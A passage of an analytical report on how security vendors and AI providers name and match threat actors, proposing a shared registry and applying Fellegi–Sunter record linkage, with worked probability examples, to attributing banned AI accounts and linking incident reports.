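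Kuo and Beck thought the main obstacle was getting companies to cooperate, much as Easterly and Martin do twenty years later. But participants in the malware scheme could share a sample and check for themselves whether two files belonged to the same threat. Actor naming lacks this advantage because a hacking group can't be sent to others for inspection.

### How Microsoft and CrowdStrike match names

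Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* describes the 2025 list as a way to translate between naming systems, with each company keeping its own. Sophos' *Threat Intelligence Executive Report* (2025) points out that the security firm Secureworks had published a similar guide to its own names since 2020. CrowdStrike argues that most earlier guides relied on researchers who judged from public reports whether two companies were describing the same group. For the new list, analysts from Microsoft and CrowdStrike directly compared what they knew.

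Such a comparison works best when both firms have observed the same activity, because each can then check whether the other's victims, servers and malware also appear in its own records. Satter and Vicens report that Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's work on attackers, said the project had helped his analysts connect Microsoft's Salt Typhoon with the group they called Operator Panda. In CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike, Microsoft aim to eliminate confusion in threat group attribution*, Joe Slowik of the data firm Dataminr said that analysts at rival companies often agree in private about which groups are the same, but that published reports tend to omit these overlaps. A joint list can make some of them public.

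Meyers's main argument for translation is that each company can keep and defend its own grouping without having to accept another's judgement. A Microsoft spokesperson told Lyons that imposing a single standard would be technologically difficult and "may affect intelligence". According to CrowdStrike, codenames also let a police force with classified evidence, a victim and an outside investigator discuss the same group without the police revealing which agency they think is behind it.

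CrowdStrike has also suggested that companies periodically write joint assessments of the most serious threats, as American intelligence agencies do in National Intelligence Estimates. According to Easterly and Martin, such proposals have made little progress.

Juan-Andres Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, told Satter and Vicens that the list was "branding-marketing-fairy dust" unless companies stopped hoarding information. The Salt Typhoon match is some evidence against him, but the two companies' announcements don't give the evidence behind individual matches, so outsiders can't check them. According to Lyons, other vendors, including Trend Micro, had asked Microsoft for details of Salt Typhoon's techniques so that they could compare the group with those they already tracked.

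### What an entry in the table asserts

Microsoft publishes its mapping as a table with three columns: its own name for an actor, the actor's origin or type, and "Other names". The last column mixes Microsoft's former names with other vendors' names. It does not show who coined each name, how the names are related, when anyone last checked the match or how confident the analysts were in it.

In some rows, the names can't all refer to the same actor, though readers will probably assume they do. CrowdStrike's LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA appears beside four North Korean actors named by Microsoft: Citrine Sleet, Diamond Sleet, Jade Sleet and Moonstone Sleet. If each were the same actor as LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA, all four would be the same actor, and Microsoft would have no reason to track them separately. CrowdStrike presumably treats the four as one group. IMPERIAL KITTEN likewise appears beside three Iranian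 actors, and APT27 beside two Chinese ones.

The companies also use "deconflicted", their word for a completed match, for more than one kind of finding. CrowdStrike (2025) gives two examples. In the first, the companies agreed that Secret Blizzard and VENOMOUS BEAR are the same Russian-linked actor. In the second, they confirmed that Volt Typhoon and VANGUARD PANDA are Chinese state-sponsored actors, which could be true of two separate groups. Microsoft's table presents both pairs the same way.

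The table also has no way to record disagreement. It lists FamousSparrow as another name for Salt Typhoon, but Lyons points out that ESET, the security firm that coined the name, considers FamousSparrow a distinct cluster. A reader who relied on the table would file ESET's FamousSparrow reports under Salt Typhoon without knowing that ESET disagrees.

Even correct entries need updating. Sophos warns that groups change their methods and goals or start working together, and that vendors gain or lose the ability to observe them. Some entries in Microsoft's table seem to be left over from earlier versions. For example, Storm-1516, a Russian propaganda operation, has its own row but is also listed as another name for Neva Flood. Microsoft (2026) issued a new version of the mapping file in March 2026, and four months later Google began replacing many of the names it used.

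### Google's new names

Google now gives each established actor a two-word name. The second word shows the actor's category: CASTLE for Chinese actors, NEPTUNE for North Koreans, RELIC for Russians, ION for Iranians and COMET for criminals. The first word identifies the actor and, where possible, comes from a name already in public use, so COLDRIVER became COLD RELIC and Turla Team became TURLA RELIC. If there is no such name, Google generates a word at random to avoid bias, and its analysts check it. Clusters at an early stage of investigation keep their UNC numbers.

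Google wants defenders to know from the name roughly what they are dealing with, which they couldn't with a label like APT1. CyberScoop's *Google’s solution to hacker name confusion?* notes that the design closely follows CrowdStrike's, in which PANDA stands for China and BEAR for Russia. This lends some support to Easterly and Martin's charge about marketing, because private evidence can explain why Google and CrowdStrike draw the boundaries of a group differently, but not why they use different words for China. The companies could share a set of category words without revealing anything about their customers.

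Google also warns that "direct, apples-to-apples comparisons between threat actors are rarely possible" because no two organisations see the same things. If so, most entries in a translation table are partial overlaps, and the table should show how large or certain each one is.

In June 2025, Google's Mandiant and Unit 42 told CyberScoop that they were already working with Microsoft and CrowdStrike on the shared list. Public contributions from either since then are hard to find. TechRadar's *Google has a new way of talking about the latest cyber threats* notes that Google's announcement doesn't mention the project. Google did publish a table of 36 renamed actors, but it pairs the new names only with Google's earlier ones. Google keeps other vendors' aliases in its threat intelligence platform.

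Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 updated its list of actors in August 2025, and a few entries now show who coined an alias. The entry for the Iranian group Agent Serpens lists Mint Sandstorm as Microsoft's name and Charming Kitten as CrowdStrike's. Many other aliases have no source listed, and "Lazarus" appears under both Jumpy Pisces and Slow Pisces, which Unit 42 describes as offshoots of the Lazarus group. Microsoft's table contains only a few of Unit 42's names and doesn't record whether Unit 42 or Google checked any row. Analysts at these companies may be doing more in private, but readers can't use that work yet.

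### Testing the analogies

Easterly and Martin's comparisons with aircraft and diseases support part of their case. NATO members can photograph an aircraft, track it on radar and compare its shape with earlier sightings. Doctors in different countries can examine patients with the same illness and send samples to a laboratory. In both cases, people who disagree about an identification can check again. Companies usually can't check another company's activity cluster this way, because the records behind it are private.

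Roa and colleagues discuss a similar comparison with astronomy. Star catalogues work because each entry gives a position, which astronomers can use to find the star in the sky and its entry in another catalogue, whatever name that catalogue uses. Names in an actor catalogue don't come with coordinates. Even with positions to match, astronomers didn't set up a working group to standardise star names until 2016.

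NATO's designations are also a poor argument against fanciful codenames, because they are codenames themselves. The alliance calls one Russian bomber the Bear.

The disease codes are a better analogy than these objections suggest, because a code doesn't always require a confirmed cause. In 2020 the World Health Organization issued one code for COVID-19 cases confirmed by a test and another for cases that doctors had diagnosed without a positive test. Everyone could use the same system and still record what they did and didn't know. A shared actor identifier could likewise label a hypothesis. Entry 4127, for example, might stand for the claim that one actor carried out a listed set of intrusions. Each company would link its own cluster to the entry and state whether it thought the cluster was the same, a part of it or only similar. If new evidence contradicted the hypothesis, the registry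 would split or retire the entry and record the change.

Mandiant already does something like this internally with provisional labels such as UNC2452. A shared registry would also need fewer tables. Roa and colleagues worked with 17 vendors' naming schemes. Translating directly between every pair would take 136 tables, while linking each scheme to a shared registry would take 17.

However, if two companies each link a cluster to the same registry entry, readers will assume that the clusters match, even though nobody has compared them directly. The registry would therefore have to record the type and date of each link and who made it. Someone would also have to decide when to split an entry, usually with less evidence than the companies involved have.

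With these additions, a registry is a translation table that links companies' names for an actor through a neutral identifier. That seems achievable, since every company could keep its own names and judgement. Requiring every company to use the same name is much less realistic, because the companies would have to agree on where one actor ends and another begins. Neither arrangement would protect a network by itself, as Forrester's *Decoding The Naming Game* objects.

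### What AI providers would have to change

AI providers are largely absent from these efforts. Microsoft's table has no GTG label, though Anthropic introduced GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 in 2025.

Anthropic's labels fit the MISP format quite well. GTG-20006 is a single term with a dash before the number, and it isn't in any dictionary and doesn't refer to a tool. OpenAI's "Fish Food" and "Trolling Stone" would not fit, and the dash in "Nine–emdash Line" isn't an ASCII character. But OpenAI uses these names for operations, so a registry would need a separate type of entry for them.

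The requirement to reuse existing names would cause more trouble. If Anthropic had to either identify GTG-20006 as Midnight Blizzard or declare it a new actor, it would be claiming more than it knows in both cases. Easterly and Martin's preference for naming the state would help with even fewer cases, because many of the people providers ban are criminals, freelancers or contractors whose clients the provider can't identify.

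A translation scheme would let providers keep their labels but require them to describe each link. The table below lists four links from providers' reports and shows how an "Other names" column could mislead readers about each.

| Provider's label | Other name | Link that the provider describes | What a plain alias would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Midnight Blizzard | Consistent with public reporting | The accounts belong to the whole group |
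| GTG-50014 | ShinyHunters | Several clusters of suspected affiliates | One confirmed actor with two names |
| OpenAI's Chinese phishing cluster, which has no name | UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388 | Overlapping activity | All three are the same group |
| Nine–emdash Line | Spamouflage | Some resemblance, no technical links | One operation with two names |

The last pair should probably stay out of an alias table, but a registry could record that OpenAI looked for a technical link and found none. Without that record, another analyst may notice the same resemblance and merge the two operations.

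OpenAI would also have to give its unnamed clusters identifiers, which could be arbitrary numbers, because nobody can link to a description reliably. Anthropic has numbers but would need to keep them stable, or at least publish the old and new forms together. If a registry listed GTG-1002 and GTG-10002 without connecting them, one Chinese group would appear as two.

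## Matching the evidence and stating a probability

An alias table either lists two names together or doesn't, so readers can't tell a near-certain match from a guess. Analysts could also compare the evidence in two reports piece by piece and publish the probability that both concern the same actor. According to Dragos' *Uncovering ICS Threat Groups*, analysts who group attacks already have to decide which features to compare and how close a match they need, but they usually do this in their heads. If they published the calculation, readers could see which evidence a link depends on and replace any figure they disagreed with.

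Statisticians use a method called record linkage to decide whether two records describe the same thing when they share no reliable identifier. Statistical agencies use it to join census and administrative files, and medical researchers use it to join patient registries.

### The Fellegi–Sunter model

The standard model comes from Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), written at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics. It compares two records one field at a time, and each field has two probabilities:

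- m is the probability that the records agree on the field if they concern the same actor.
- u is the probability that they agree if they concern different actors.

Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to a free linkage program, says that m largely measures data quality and u measures coincidence. Two records of one person might show the same date of birth 98% of the time and differ otherwise because of typing errors. Two unrelated people might share a surname less than 1% of the time. For attackers, m also depends on how often they change their habits and tools.

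If the records agree on a field, the analyst multiplies the odds of a match by m/u. If they disagree, the analyst multiplies the odds by (1−m)/(1−u). Both fractions are likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more probable the observation is if the records share an actor than if they don't. Odds of 1:4 are the same as a probability of 20%. The whole calculation is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × the ratio for each field

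match probability = odds after ÷ (1 + odds after)

Fellegi and Sunter use the logarithms of the ratios, so analysts can add the logarithms instead of multiplying the ratios. Agreement on a rare value gets a larger ratio than agreement on a common one, because unrelated records rarely share a rare value by chance. Agreement on an unusual surname counts for more than agreement on "Smith", and two attackers who both write in Icelandic are a better match than two who both write in English.

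A field that is missing from either record gets a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. Misuse reports have many such gaps because providers and vendors see different parts of an operation. An analyst who treated "not reported" as "different" would often count one actor as two. But a ratio of 1 is only right if the gap has nothing to do with who the actor is. If a provider withholds details mainly in cases involving one country, a missing field is some evidence that the case involves that country.

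The model also assumes the fields are independent once we know whether the records match. For unrelated actors, this means an accidental agreement on one field doesn't make one on another field more likely. This assumption causes most of the problems in the example below.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a user banned by an AI provider is a particular actor in a vendor's catalogue of 200. The analyst assumes for now that the user is in the catalogue and is equally likely to be any of the 200. The odds that the user is this actor are then 1:199, a probability of 0.5%. All the figures in the table are invented.

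| Field | m | u | Ratio if the reports agree | Ratio if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| Working hours | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Targets | 0.7 | 0.05 | 14 | 0.32 |
| Publicly available malware | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Registration email | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 3,000 | 0.70 |

The reports match on the first four fields, and neither includes an email address. Multiplying 9, 4, 14 and 2 gives 1,008, so the odds become 1,008:199 and the match probability is about 84%. If the targets had differed, the probability would have been 10%.

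However, people who speak the same language often live in the same time zone. The table's value of u for working hours, 0.2, covers all pairs of unrelated actors. Among unrelated actors who share a language, perhaps 80% also share working hours. If so, the ratio for working hours is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and the match in hours adds no evidence beyond the shared language. The first calculation therefore counted part of the evidence twice, and correcting it lowers the product to 252 and the probability to 56%.

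Targets can also depend on language. For example, many Chinese-speaking groups are interested in Taiwan. If 35% of unrelated actors with the same language also had the same targets, the ratio for targets would be 2 instead of 14, and the match probability would drop to 15%.

If both reports also contain the same registration email, the match becomes much more likely. Attackers change addresses often, so m is only 0.3, but two unrelated actors almost never use the same one. The ratio of 3,000 raises the product from 252 to 756,000 and the probability to over 99.9%. Different addresses would only slightly lower the probability of a match, since the ratio for disagreement is 0.70. OpenAI had this kind of evidence when it found that an address used for one of its banned accounts had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

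The email also makes the starting odds less important. If the catalogue had 1,000 actors instead of 200, the odds would start at 1:999. The match on language, targets and malware would then give a probability of 20% instead of 56%, but adding the email would still give about 99.9%. So a probability based on weak clues depends heavily on the starting odds, which the analyst may have guessed.

Every number in the table applies only to the question of whether the two reports describe the same group. If the question were whether both actors work for the same state, the starting odds would be much higher, because there are fewer states than groups. The ratio for targets would be lower, because groups working for other states may also attack the same victims. Analysts who publish a probability therefore have to say what the two records are supposed to share.

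### Finding m and u

One of the two methods Fellegi and Sunter propose for estimating these probabilities is to calculate them directly from how common each value is and how often records contain errors. Public catalogues offer some help with estimating u. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) counts how many groups in MITRE ATT&CK use each technique. Of the 152 groups in the catalogue, 79 trick victims into opening a malicious file, so two different groups picked at random would both use that technique about 27% of the time. Finding it in two reports is therefore weak evidence of a match.

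Rare techniques are better evidence, but many groups don't have one. Only 34% of the ATT&CK groups have a technique that no other group in the catalogue uses, while 73% have malware or another program of their own. But in Malpedia, which covers about five times as many groups, only 24% do. Saha and colleagues attribute the drop to thin reporting on less famous groups. They also warn that a behaviour can look unique only because nobody has yet reported another group using it, in which case u is higher than the catalogue suggests.

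The other way needs no confirmed matches. An analyst takes three independent fields and counts how often pairs of records agree on each field, on each combination of two fields and on all three. This gives seven equations with seven unknowns: three values of m, three of u and the number of true matches. Modern programs usually use expectation–maximisation instead, as *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) describes. The program starts with initial estimates of m and u, calculates a match probability for every pair, uses those probabilities to revise the estimates, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

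Both of these unlabelled methods rely on the tendency of some fields to agree together, and assume this is because some pairs are true matches. If the fields are related for another reason, as language and time zone are, the estimates will be wrong. Fellegi and Sunter also warn that the estimates vary a lot unless the files are large. AI providers have published at most a few hundred cases, so for now their values of m would be mostly guesswork. Estimating u is easier, because almost any two reports picked at random concern different actors.

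Someone first has to turn prose reports into fields. Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* warns that Splink isn't designed to match a single column of free text. Language models can extract the fields, but they make mistakes. In *CortexCTI*, Cheng, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on coding attackers' techniques from passages in security reports. The best model was right 75% of the time. The model they used to build their database was right 61% of the time, and it most often erred by choosing a closely related technique. Such errors lower m, because two accurate reports about one actor can end up with different codes.

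### Blocking

Comparing every record in one file of 100,000 with every record in another of the same size would take ten billion comparisons. Linkage programs avoid most of them by blocking, which means comparing only records that agree on something, such as the first sounds of a surname. Blocking increases the number of false splits, because two records of the same person are never compared if they fall into different blocks.

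Misuse reports are few enough that analysts may not need blocking. Roa and colleagues collected 13,371 security reports, which make about 89 million pairs, and a computer can compare them all. If analysts do use blocking, they should not group reports by suspected country. The country is itself an attribution, and if one report names the wrong country, the program would never compare it with the reports that could correct it.

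### How well linkage works on other records

*Probabilistic Record Linkage of Two Gun Violence Data Sets* (Horng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) linked two American databases of shootings, with 36,245 and 30,592 records, that share no case numbers. It compared records only within the same state, using the city, date, zip code and number of people killed. The program fastLink classified a pair as a match if the probability exceeded 0.85, and it found 27,420 matches in about two minutes.

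Checking the results took several days, and only 942 of the matches had enough public detail to check. Of these, 849 (90%) were right, 72 were wrong and 21 were unclear. But the sample wasn't random. It came from public lists of events such as mass shootings and killings of children, which probably have better records than other shootings. The check also didn't measure how many true matches the program had missed. Actors may also be harder to match than shootings, because a shooting happens at one place on one date, while an actor operates in many places for years and may try to hide.

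Linkage does much worse when the fields are weak. Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026), in *FlexRL*, simulated two files of 250 and 300 people, with 200 people in both and four fields to compare. Errors were rare, but one field could change over time, as an address does. On average, fastLink found 102 of the 200 true matches and added 43 false ones. Their own program, FlexRL, found 88 true matches when it treated changes as errors and 114 when it allowed for change. In both cases about 18% of its links were false. Attackers change their servers and tools more often than most people move house, so a model for linking actors would also need to allow for change.

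### When to link

Suppose the probability of a match is p. If the analyst links the two reports, the link is a false merge with probability 1−p, so the expected cost is (1−p) × C(merge). If the analyst keeps them apart, the expected cost is p × C(split). Linking is cheaper when

(1−p) × C(merge) < p × C(split)

which rearranges to

p > C(merge) / [C(merge) + C(split)]

If a false merge is nine times as harmful as a false split, the threshold for merging is 9/10, or 90%. In the worked example, the match with the shared email meets this threshold, but the probabilities of 84% and 56% do not.

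The best argument for publishing a probability is probably that readers can apply their own thresholds, whereas an alias table has to use one threshold for all of them. A company deciding which suspicious domains to watch may be harmed about as much by a missed link as by a false one. Its threshold is then 50%, so it should act on the 56% match. A prosecutor who thinks a false link is 99 times worse than a missed one needs a probability of at least 99%.

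Fellegi and Sunter's method can link a pair, reject it or send it to a person for review. The user first chooses how often unmatched pairs may be linked and how often matched pairs may be missed. The method then ranks pairs by the product of their likelihood ratios, links those at the top, rejects those at the bottom and leaves as few as possible for review. Because it controls errors separately among matched and unmatched pairs, it doesn't need starting odds, but it also doesn't produce a match probability. Programs like Splink use starting odds to calculate one.

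The calculation can also include review. Suppose a false link still counts nine times as much as a false split, and a review always finds the right answer but counts 30% as much as a false split. Expected loss is then lowest if we link matches above about 97%, reject those below 30% and review everything in between, including the 84% and 56% matches. In practice, a reviewer with only the published reports may be unable to settle the question. The pair should then stay marked as unresolved, with its probability.

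### From pairs to groups

Pairwise probabilities can contradict each other. Suppose a program gives a 95% probability that reports A and B concern the same actor, 95% for B and C, and 5% for A and C. These can't all be right, because the first two imply at least a 90% chance that all three reports concern one actor, so the figure for A and C must also be at least 90%. The program can produce this contradiction because it calculates each pair separately.

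When neither of two files contains duplicates, a program linking them can simplify the matching by allowing each record only one partner. That doesn't work for misuse reports, since dozens may describe the same actor. Linking them also requires clustering, which sorts all the reports into groups at once.

The simplest form of clustering puts reports together if any chain of links connects them. One false link can join two large groups, as Roa and colleagues found in public alias data. A long chain can be unreliable even if each link is probably right. If ten links each have a 95% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. A stricter rule adds a report to a group only if it matches most of the reports already there, which prevents some false merges but causes more false splits.

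Some statistical models give a probability to each possible grouping of the reports instead of deciding on each pair separately. Robach and colleagues list a free package, multilink, that does this. An analyst could then publish the total probability of the groupings that put A and C together, and the figures for different pairs could not contradict each other.

Clustering usually assigns each report to exactly one actor, but actors can overlap, or one can be part of another. Microsoft treats Storm-2945 as part of Midnight Blizzard, so a report on Storm-2945 belongs to both. Analysts would have to cluster the reports separately for each level, perhaps once for teams and once for the organisations behind them.

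### Mandiant's similarity scores

By 2019 Mandiant's analysts were tracking about 50 named groups and thousands of unattributed clusters, too many to compare by hand. *Going ATOMIC* (Berninger, 2019) describes a program that suggested which clusters to merge. The program treats the file on each cluster as a document with several topics, such as malware, infrastructure and ways of communicating. Each topic lists terms, such as the name of a malware family, and how often analysts recorded each one.

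The program gives a term a high score if it makes up a large share of a cluster's entries on a topic but appears in few other clusters. Spear-phishing scores close to zero because nearly every group uses it, while custom malware scores high. Scoring rare terms higher has much the same effect as a small u in the Fellegi–Sunter model. The program then measures how similar two clusters' scores are on each topic. It compares proportions instead of totals, so a small new cluster can closely resemble a group with years of history.

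The team first combined the topics into a single score by averaging them, but the analysts felt that malware should matter more than, for example, the location of servers, and they couldn't find weights that were free of their own biases. The team also couldn't learn the weights from past decisions, because analysts had examined only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. So the team made thousands of fake clusters by randomly sampling the files of well-known groups, and counted two samples as a match only if they came from the same group. They then used regression to find the weights that best separated matches from non-matches.

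Mandiant began using the program in December 2018. By March 2019 it had helped analysts discover, investigate or justify dozens of merges. Berninger doesn't say how many suggestions the analysts rejected or how many merges later proved wrong.

The fake clusters solved the shortage of examples, but they carried over any mistakes in the original files. If analysts had wrongly merged two actors, the program would have learned that their activities match. The test is also easier than the real task, because two samples from one file may describe the same break-in, while a new cluster may come from an operation with new servers and malware.

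The program's output is a similarity score, not a match probability. Even if the regression produced a figure that looked like a probability, that figure would depend on the proportion of matches in the training data. For example, if half the training pairs were matches, an output of 84% would correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 5. For a real pair with starting odds of 1:199, that ratio gives a match probability of less than 3%. The difference doesn't matter much when analysts use the scores to decide what to look at next, but it would matter if a company published them.

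### Microsoft's tracking model

In 2021 Microsoft described a model that estimates which known group is behind an attack in progress and what the attackers will probably do next. The model learned from past incidents that analysts had labelled with a group's name. It represents each incident as a list of techniques, mostly from ATT&CK, each marked as used or not used.

The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect facts that affect each other's probability. In Microsoft's simplified example, the chance that attackers disable security software depends on whether they have already scanned the network and copied over their tools. Each fact has a table that gives its probability for every combination of the facts that point to it. If the evidence doesn't show whether something happened, the model averages over both possibilities.

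This structure can solve the problem with language and working hours in the worked example. An arrow between the two would add a table showing how often working hours agree among actors who share a language, so the model wouldn't count the same clue twice. Filling in the tables takes data, and Microsoft had few labelled incidents relative to the number of techniques, so its analysts chose many of the arrows and supplied starting estimates, which the model updated as new incidents came in. The resulting probabilities depend partly on the analysts' judgement, which other people can at least inspect.

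Microsoft reports one case. An attacker entered a company's network through Remote Desktop, copied over some tools and began running them. Two minutes into the attack, the model's confidence that a particular ransomware group was responsible passed a threshold. Analysts confirmed the attribution and warned the customer, who stopped the attack before the group could encrypt anything. Microsoft doesn't report how often the model's attributions were wrong. An error might have done little harm in this case, because the customer needed to stop the attack whoever was behind it. A published accusation would need much better evidence that the model is accurate.

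### Newer systems

Many malware attribution programs must assign every sample to one of the groups in their training data, even when it comes from a different group. *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (Williams, Sobey and Karafili, 2026) describes a program that can leave a sample unlabelled. It has a pair of classifiers for each group, trained to recognise that group's malware. The program runs the classifiers in order, starting with the most reliable, until one matches the sample to its group. If none does, the sample stays unlabelled. Compared with a standard program, this gave 52% fewer wrong attributions and only 3% fewer correct ones.

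In the hardest test, 87% of the samples came from 60 groups that the program had never seen. It left 94% of those samples unlabelled, and its precision on samples from groups it knew was 92%. Out of every 1,000 samples, 130 would come from known groups, and about 52 of the 870 from unknown groups would get a false label. Even if the program labelled all 130 correctly, more than a quarter of its labels would be wrong. New actors probably make up a large share of the people that AI providers ban, so programs for linking their accounts would face the same problem.

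*ARCANE* (Weinberg, 2026) tested whether evidence from several campaigns makes an actor easier to recognise. The evidence comes from beacons, which are trackers hidden in stolen files that send back information when the attacker opens the files. Because no public data of this kind exists, Weinberg simulated eight state-backed actors with twelve campaigns each. Weinberg's program identified the right actor 30.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A simpler method, which compared each campaign with an average profile of each actor, got 43.2%, although the gap between the two methods could be due to chance.

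Weinberg blames the similarity of the actors. Two campaigns by the same actor had an average similarity of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two by different actors had 0.80. More past campaigns didn't help, and the actors' attempts at disguise made little difference. But the program's formula is also to blame. Leaving aside a discount for older campaigns, it multiplies the odds by 1.98 for a typical match and by 1.92 for a typical non-match, so a similarity of 0.80 counts as support for a match even though unrelated actors usually reach it. A proper likelihood ratio would compare how often matching and non-matching pairs reach that score. Since the actors were simulated, the study doesn't show how similar real ones are.

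Cheng and colleagues' system, CortexCTI, links reports without calculating probabilities. A language model extracts names from 321 vendor reports, and the system merges two names if they share an identifier, if they have the same standardised spelling, or if a report explicitly calls them aliases. It keeps links marked "possibly same" out of the merged groups, so that a doubtful match can't cause further merges. Cheng and colleagues compared the results with 50 sets of reports that experts had already grouped by adversary. On average, the best-matching group for each set contained 90% of the set's reports, and 93% of the reports in the group belonged to the set. The system reproduced 27 of the 50 sets exactly.

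However, the correct answers came from a benchmark, *CTIConnect* (2025), which used aliases to build the sets, for instance by treating APT29, Cozy Bear and Nobelium as one actor. The test mainly shows that CortexCTI can reproduce accepted groupings, and can't show whether they are right. Because the system depends on names and stated aliases, it would also do poorly on two reports that use different names and don't mention each other, which is when matching the evidence would help most.

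### Few confirmed answers

A published probability of 80% is only useful if matches given that probability prove right about 80% of the time. Checking this requires cases in which we know who the actor was, but confessions and convictions are rare, so most of the "correct" labels in attribution research are other analysts' conclusions. *APT-ClaritySet* (2025), a malware collection that standardises attackers' aliases, estimates that 96.43% of its attributions are accurate. Such an estimate can't be more reliable than the attributions the checkers accepted as true.

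AI providers could create better test cases. A provider sometimes knows from payment records or uploaded files that one person controlled several accounts. It could withhold that evidence from the linkage model, run the model on the rest and count how often it matched the accounts. This would resemble Mandiant's fake clusters, but the correct answers would come from independent evidence. The test cases would still over-represent careless actors, because the provider can only include people who left such evidence behind.

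Until better tests exist, analysts could publish a range. In the worked example, the result is 56% if working hours don't count as separate evidence and 84% if they do, so an honest summary would be "roughly 55–85%, depending on how closely language and working hours are related". Reporting only 84% would greatly overstate what the analyst knows.

### Evidence that overlaps

Fellegi and Sunter believed that their method would work well even when fields were related, if the files contained enough identifying information. Without it, the results can be very poor. *CVPL* (2026) reports a test on tables altered to protect privacy while preserving the relationships between fields. The Fellegi–Sunter method linked 93% of the records, but only 13% of those links were correct. Those tables were deliberately hard to match, but many misuse reports also contain several related clues and no strong identifier.

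An analyst can deal with this by combining related fields into one, so that "writes Chinese and works Beijing office hours" gets a single ratio. Statisticians have extended the Fellegi–Sunter model to estimate how fields depend on each other, and a Bayesian network like Microsoft's models that dependence explicitly. All these methods need data on how often unrelated actors share the whole combination. Without such data, the cautious choice is to count only the most informative of the related clues.

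### Planted evidence

Attackers can imitate each other on purpose. *An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare* (Shakarian, 2014) stresses how easily an adversary can plant false evidence. *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (2016) adds that analysts need to consider explicitly whether someone is trying to deceive them. Both papers propose formal systems that weigh the arguments for and against each suspect and record the reasoning.

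Record linkage can also allow for deception by raising u. In the worked example, unrelated actors share an email address by coincidence once in 10,000 cases. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that an unrelated actor has hijacked the mailbox or planted the address. Then u rises from 0.0001 to about 0.01, and the ratio falls from 3,000 to about 30. Combined with language, targets and malware, the email now gives a match probability of about 97% instead of over 99.9%. If the chance of deception is above roughly 4%, the match probability falls below the threshold of 0.9.

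Even a small chance of deception limits how much any one clue can prove, however rare the clue is. An imitator may also copy another actor's language, targets and working hours, which would make all of those clues misleading together. Evidence is more reliable when an attacker doesn't know about it or would find it hard to fake. For example, an attacker can reuse a domain name from a public report but can't easily imitate habits that an AI provider has never published.

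### Reports that copy one source

Two reports can agree because one repeats the other. In the worked example, language, targets and malware gave a 56% probability of a match. If a second report repeats the finding about targets and the analyst counts it as new evidence, the odds are multiplied by 14 again. Although nobody has observed anything new, the probability rises to 95%, which is above the threshold of 0.9.

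Copying is common among public sources. Saha and colleagues point out that Malpedia includes data from MISP's catalogue of actors, and they found that 522 of the 930 report links in ATT&CK also appear in Malpedia. The same detail about a group in all three catalogues may therefore come from a single report. Labels in different datasets can also agree because of copying. When Williams and colleagues combined two malware collections, 514 samples appeared in both, and 99% of them had the same group label. But if both collections took their labels from the same vendors' reports, the match shows only that the labels were copied consistently.

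A published match would have to list the original observation behind each piece of evidence, who made it and when, so that analysts could count each observation only once, however many reports repeat it. Outsiders can't do this for the hotel Wi-Fi campaign because Microsoft and Anthropic haven't said which details in their reports are separate observations. The companies would have to identify those details themselves or compare their evidence privately, for example by matching encrypted fields.

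## Linking incidents and techniques without naming an actor

A hospital that reads about an AI-assisted break-in mainly needs to know how the attackers got in, what they did next and whether its own systems have the same weakness. Knowing the attackers' other names doesn't help with any of this. The research firm Forrester argues that consistent names won't improve defences by themselves, because security teams rarely act on a name. They get more from indicators, techniques and information about which industries, countries and technologies an attack affects.

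Forrester does think inconsistent names create extra work for companies. A company that wants to check its defences against a particular group has to find that group in each vendor's reports, and some companies maintain their own lists of equivalent names. Forrester therefore wants an open service that takes any alias and returns a single identifier for the actor. It would prefer a neutral organisation to run the service, since vendors have an interest in promoting their own names. But whoever ran it would still have to decide which names refer to the same actor.

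An analyst can connect two reports without naming an actor if they describe the same break-in, or connect two break-ins if the attackers used the same method. *High Stakes, Low Certainty* (van der Horst, Kho and colleagues, 2025), a study of ransomware investigations, distinguishes absolute attribution, which identifies the attacker, from relative attribution, which only links an attack to an earlier one. Relative attribution is enough for most defenders, but some people need a name, such as a victim checking whether a ransom payment would break sanctions.

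### How incident databases combine reports

In the AI Incident Database, many reports can share one incident number. If another newspaper covers an event or a victim sues, editors attach the new article or court filing to the existing incident, according to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026).

Editors can also connect incidents without knowing who was responsible. They call an incident a variant of another if it involves the same AI system and has similar causes and harms. If two incidents share only a method, a campaign or a lawsuit, editors can mark them as related. Editors may number a campaign and one attack within it as separate incidents, so the incident count doesn't show how many attacks or attackers there were.

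Incident records in the AI Incident Database have no field for a perpetrator. If criminals used Claude for phishing, editors would enter Anthropic as the developer and the criminals as the deployer, the field used for hospitals and employers in other incidents. Editors express doubt with words like "allegedly" or in a note, rather than with a confidence value. They also must not treat an account's country, language or themes as proof that a state controls it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, which reviews more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty in such records is unavoidable.

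Under the October 2026 rules, editors enter a role, such as "scammers", if the evidence supports one, and otherwise name nobody. They no longer enter "Unknown Actor". Older entries show how such placeholders can mislead readers. For Incident 147, in which fraudsters reportedly used a cloned voice to deceive a Hong Kong bank manager, the AI Incident Database listed the deployer as "Unknown transnational fraud ring". It also linked an entry for "Unknown deepfake technology" to both this fraud and a later one, in which someone impersonated customers of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX on video calls. The shared entry means only that nobody had identified the tool in either case, but a reader could take it as evidence that the two frauds used the same tool.

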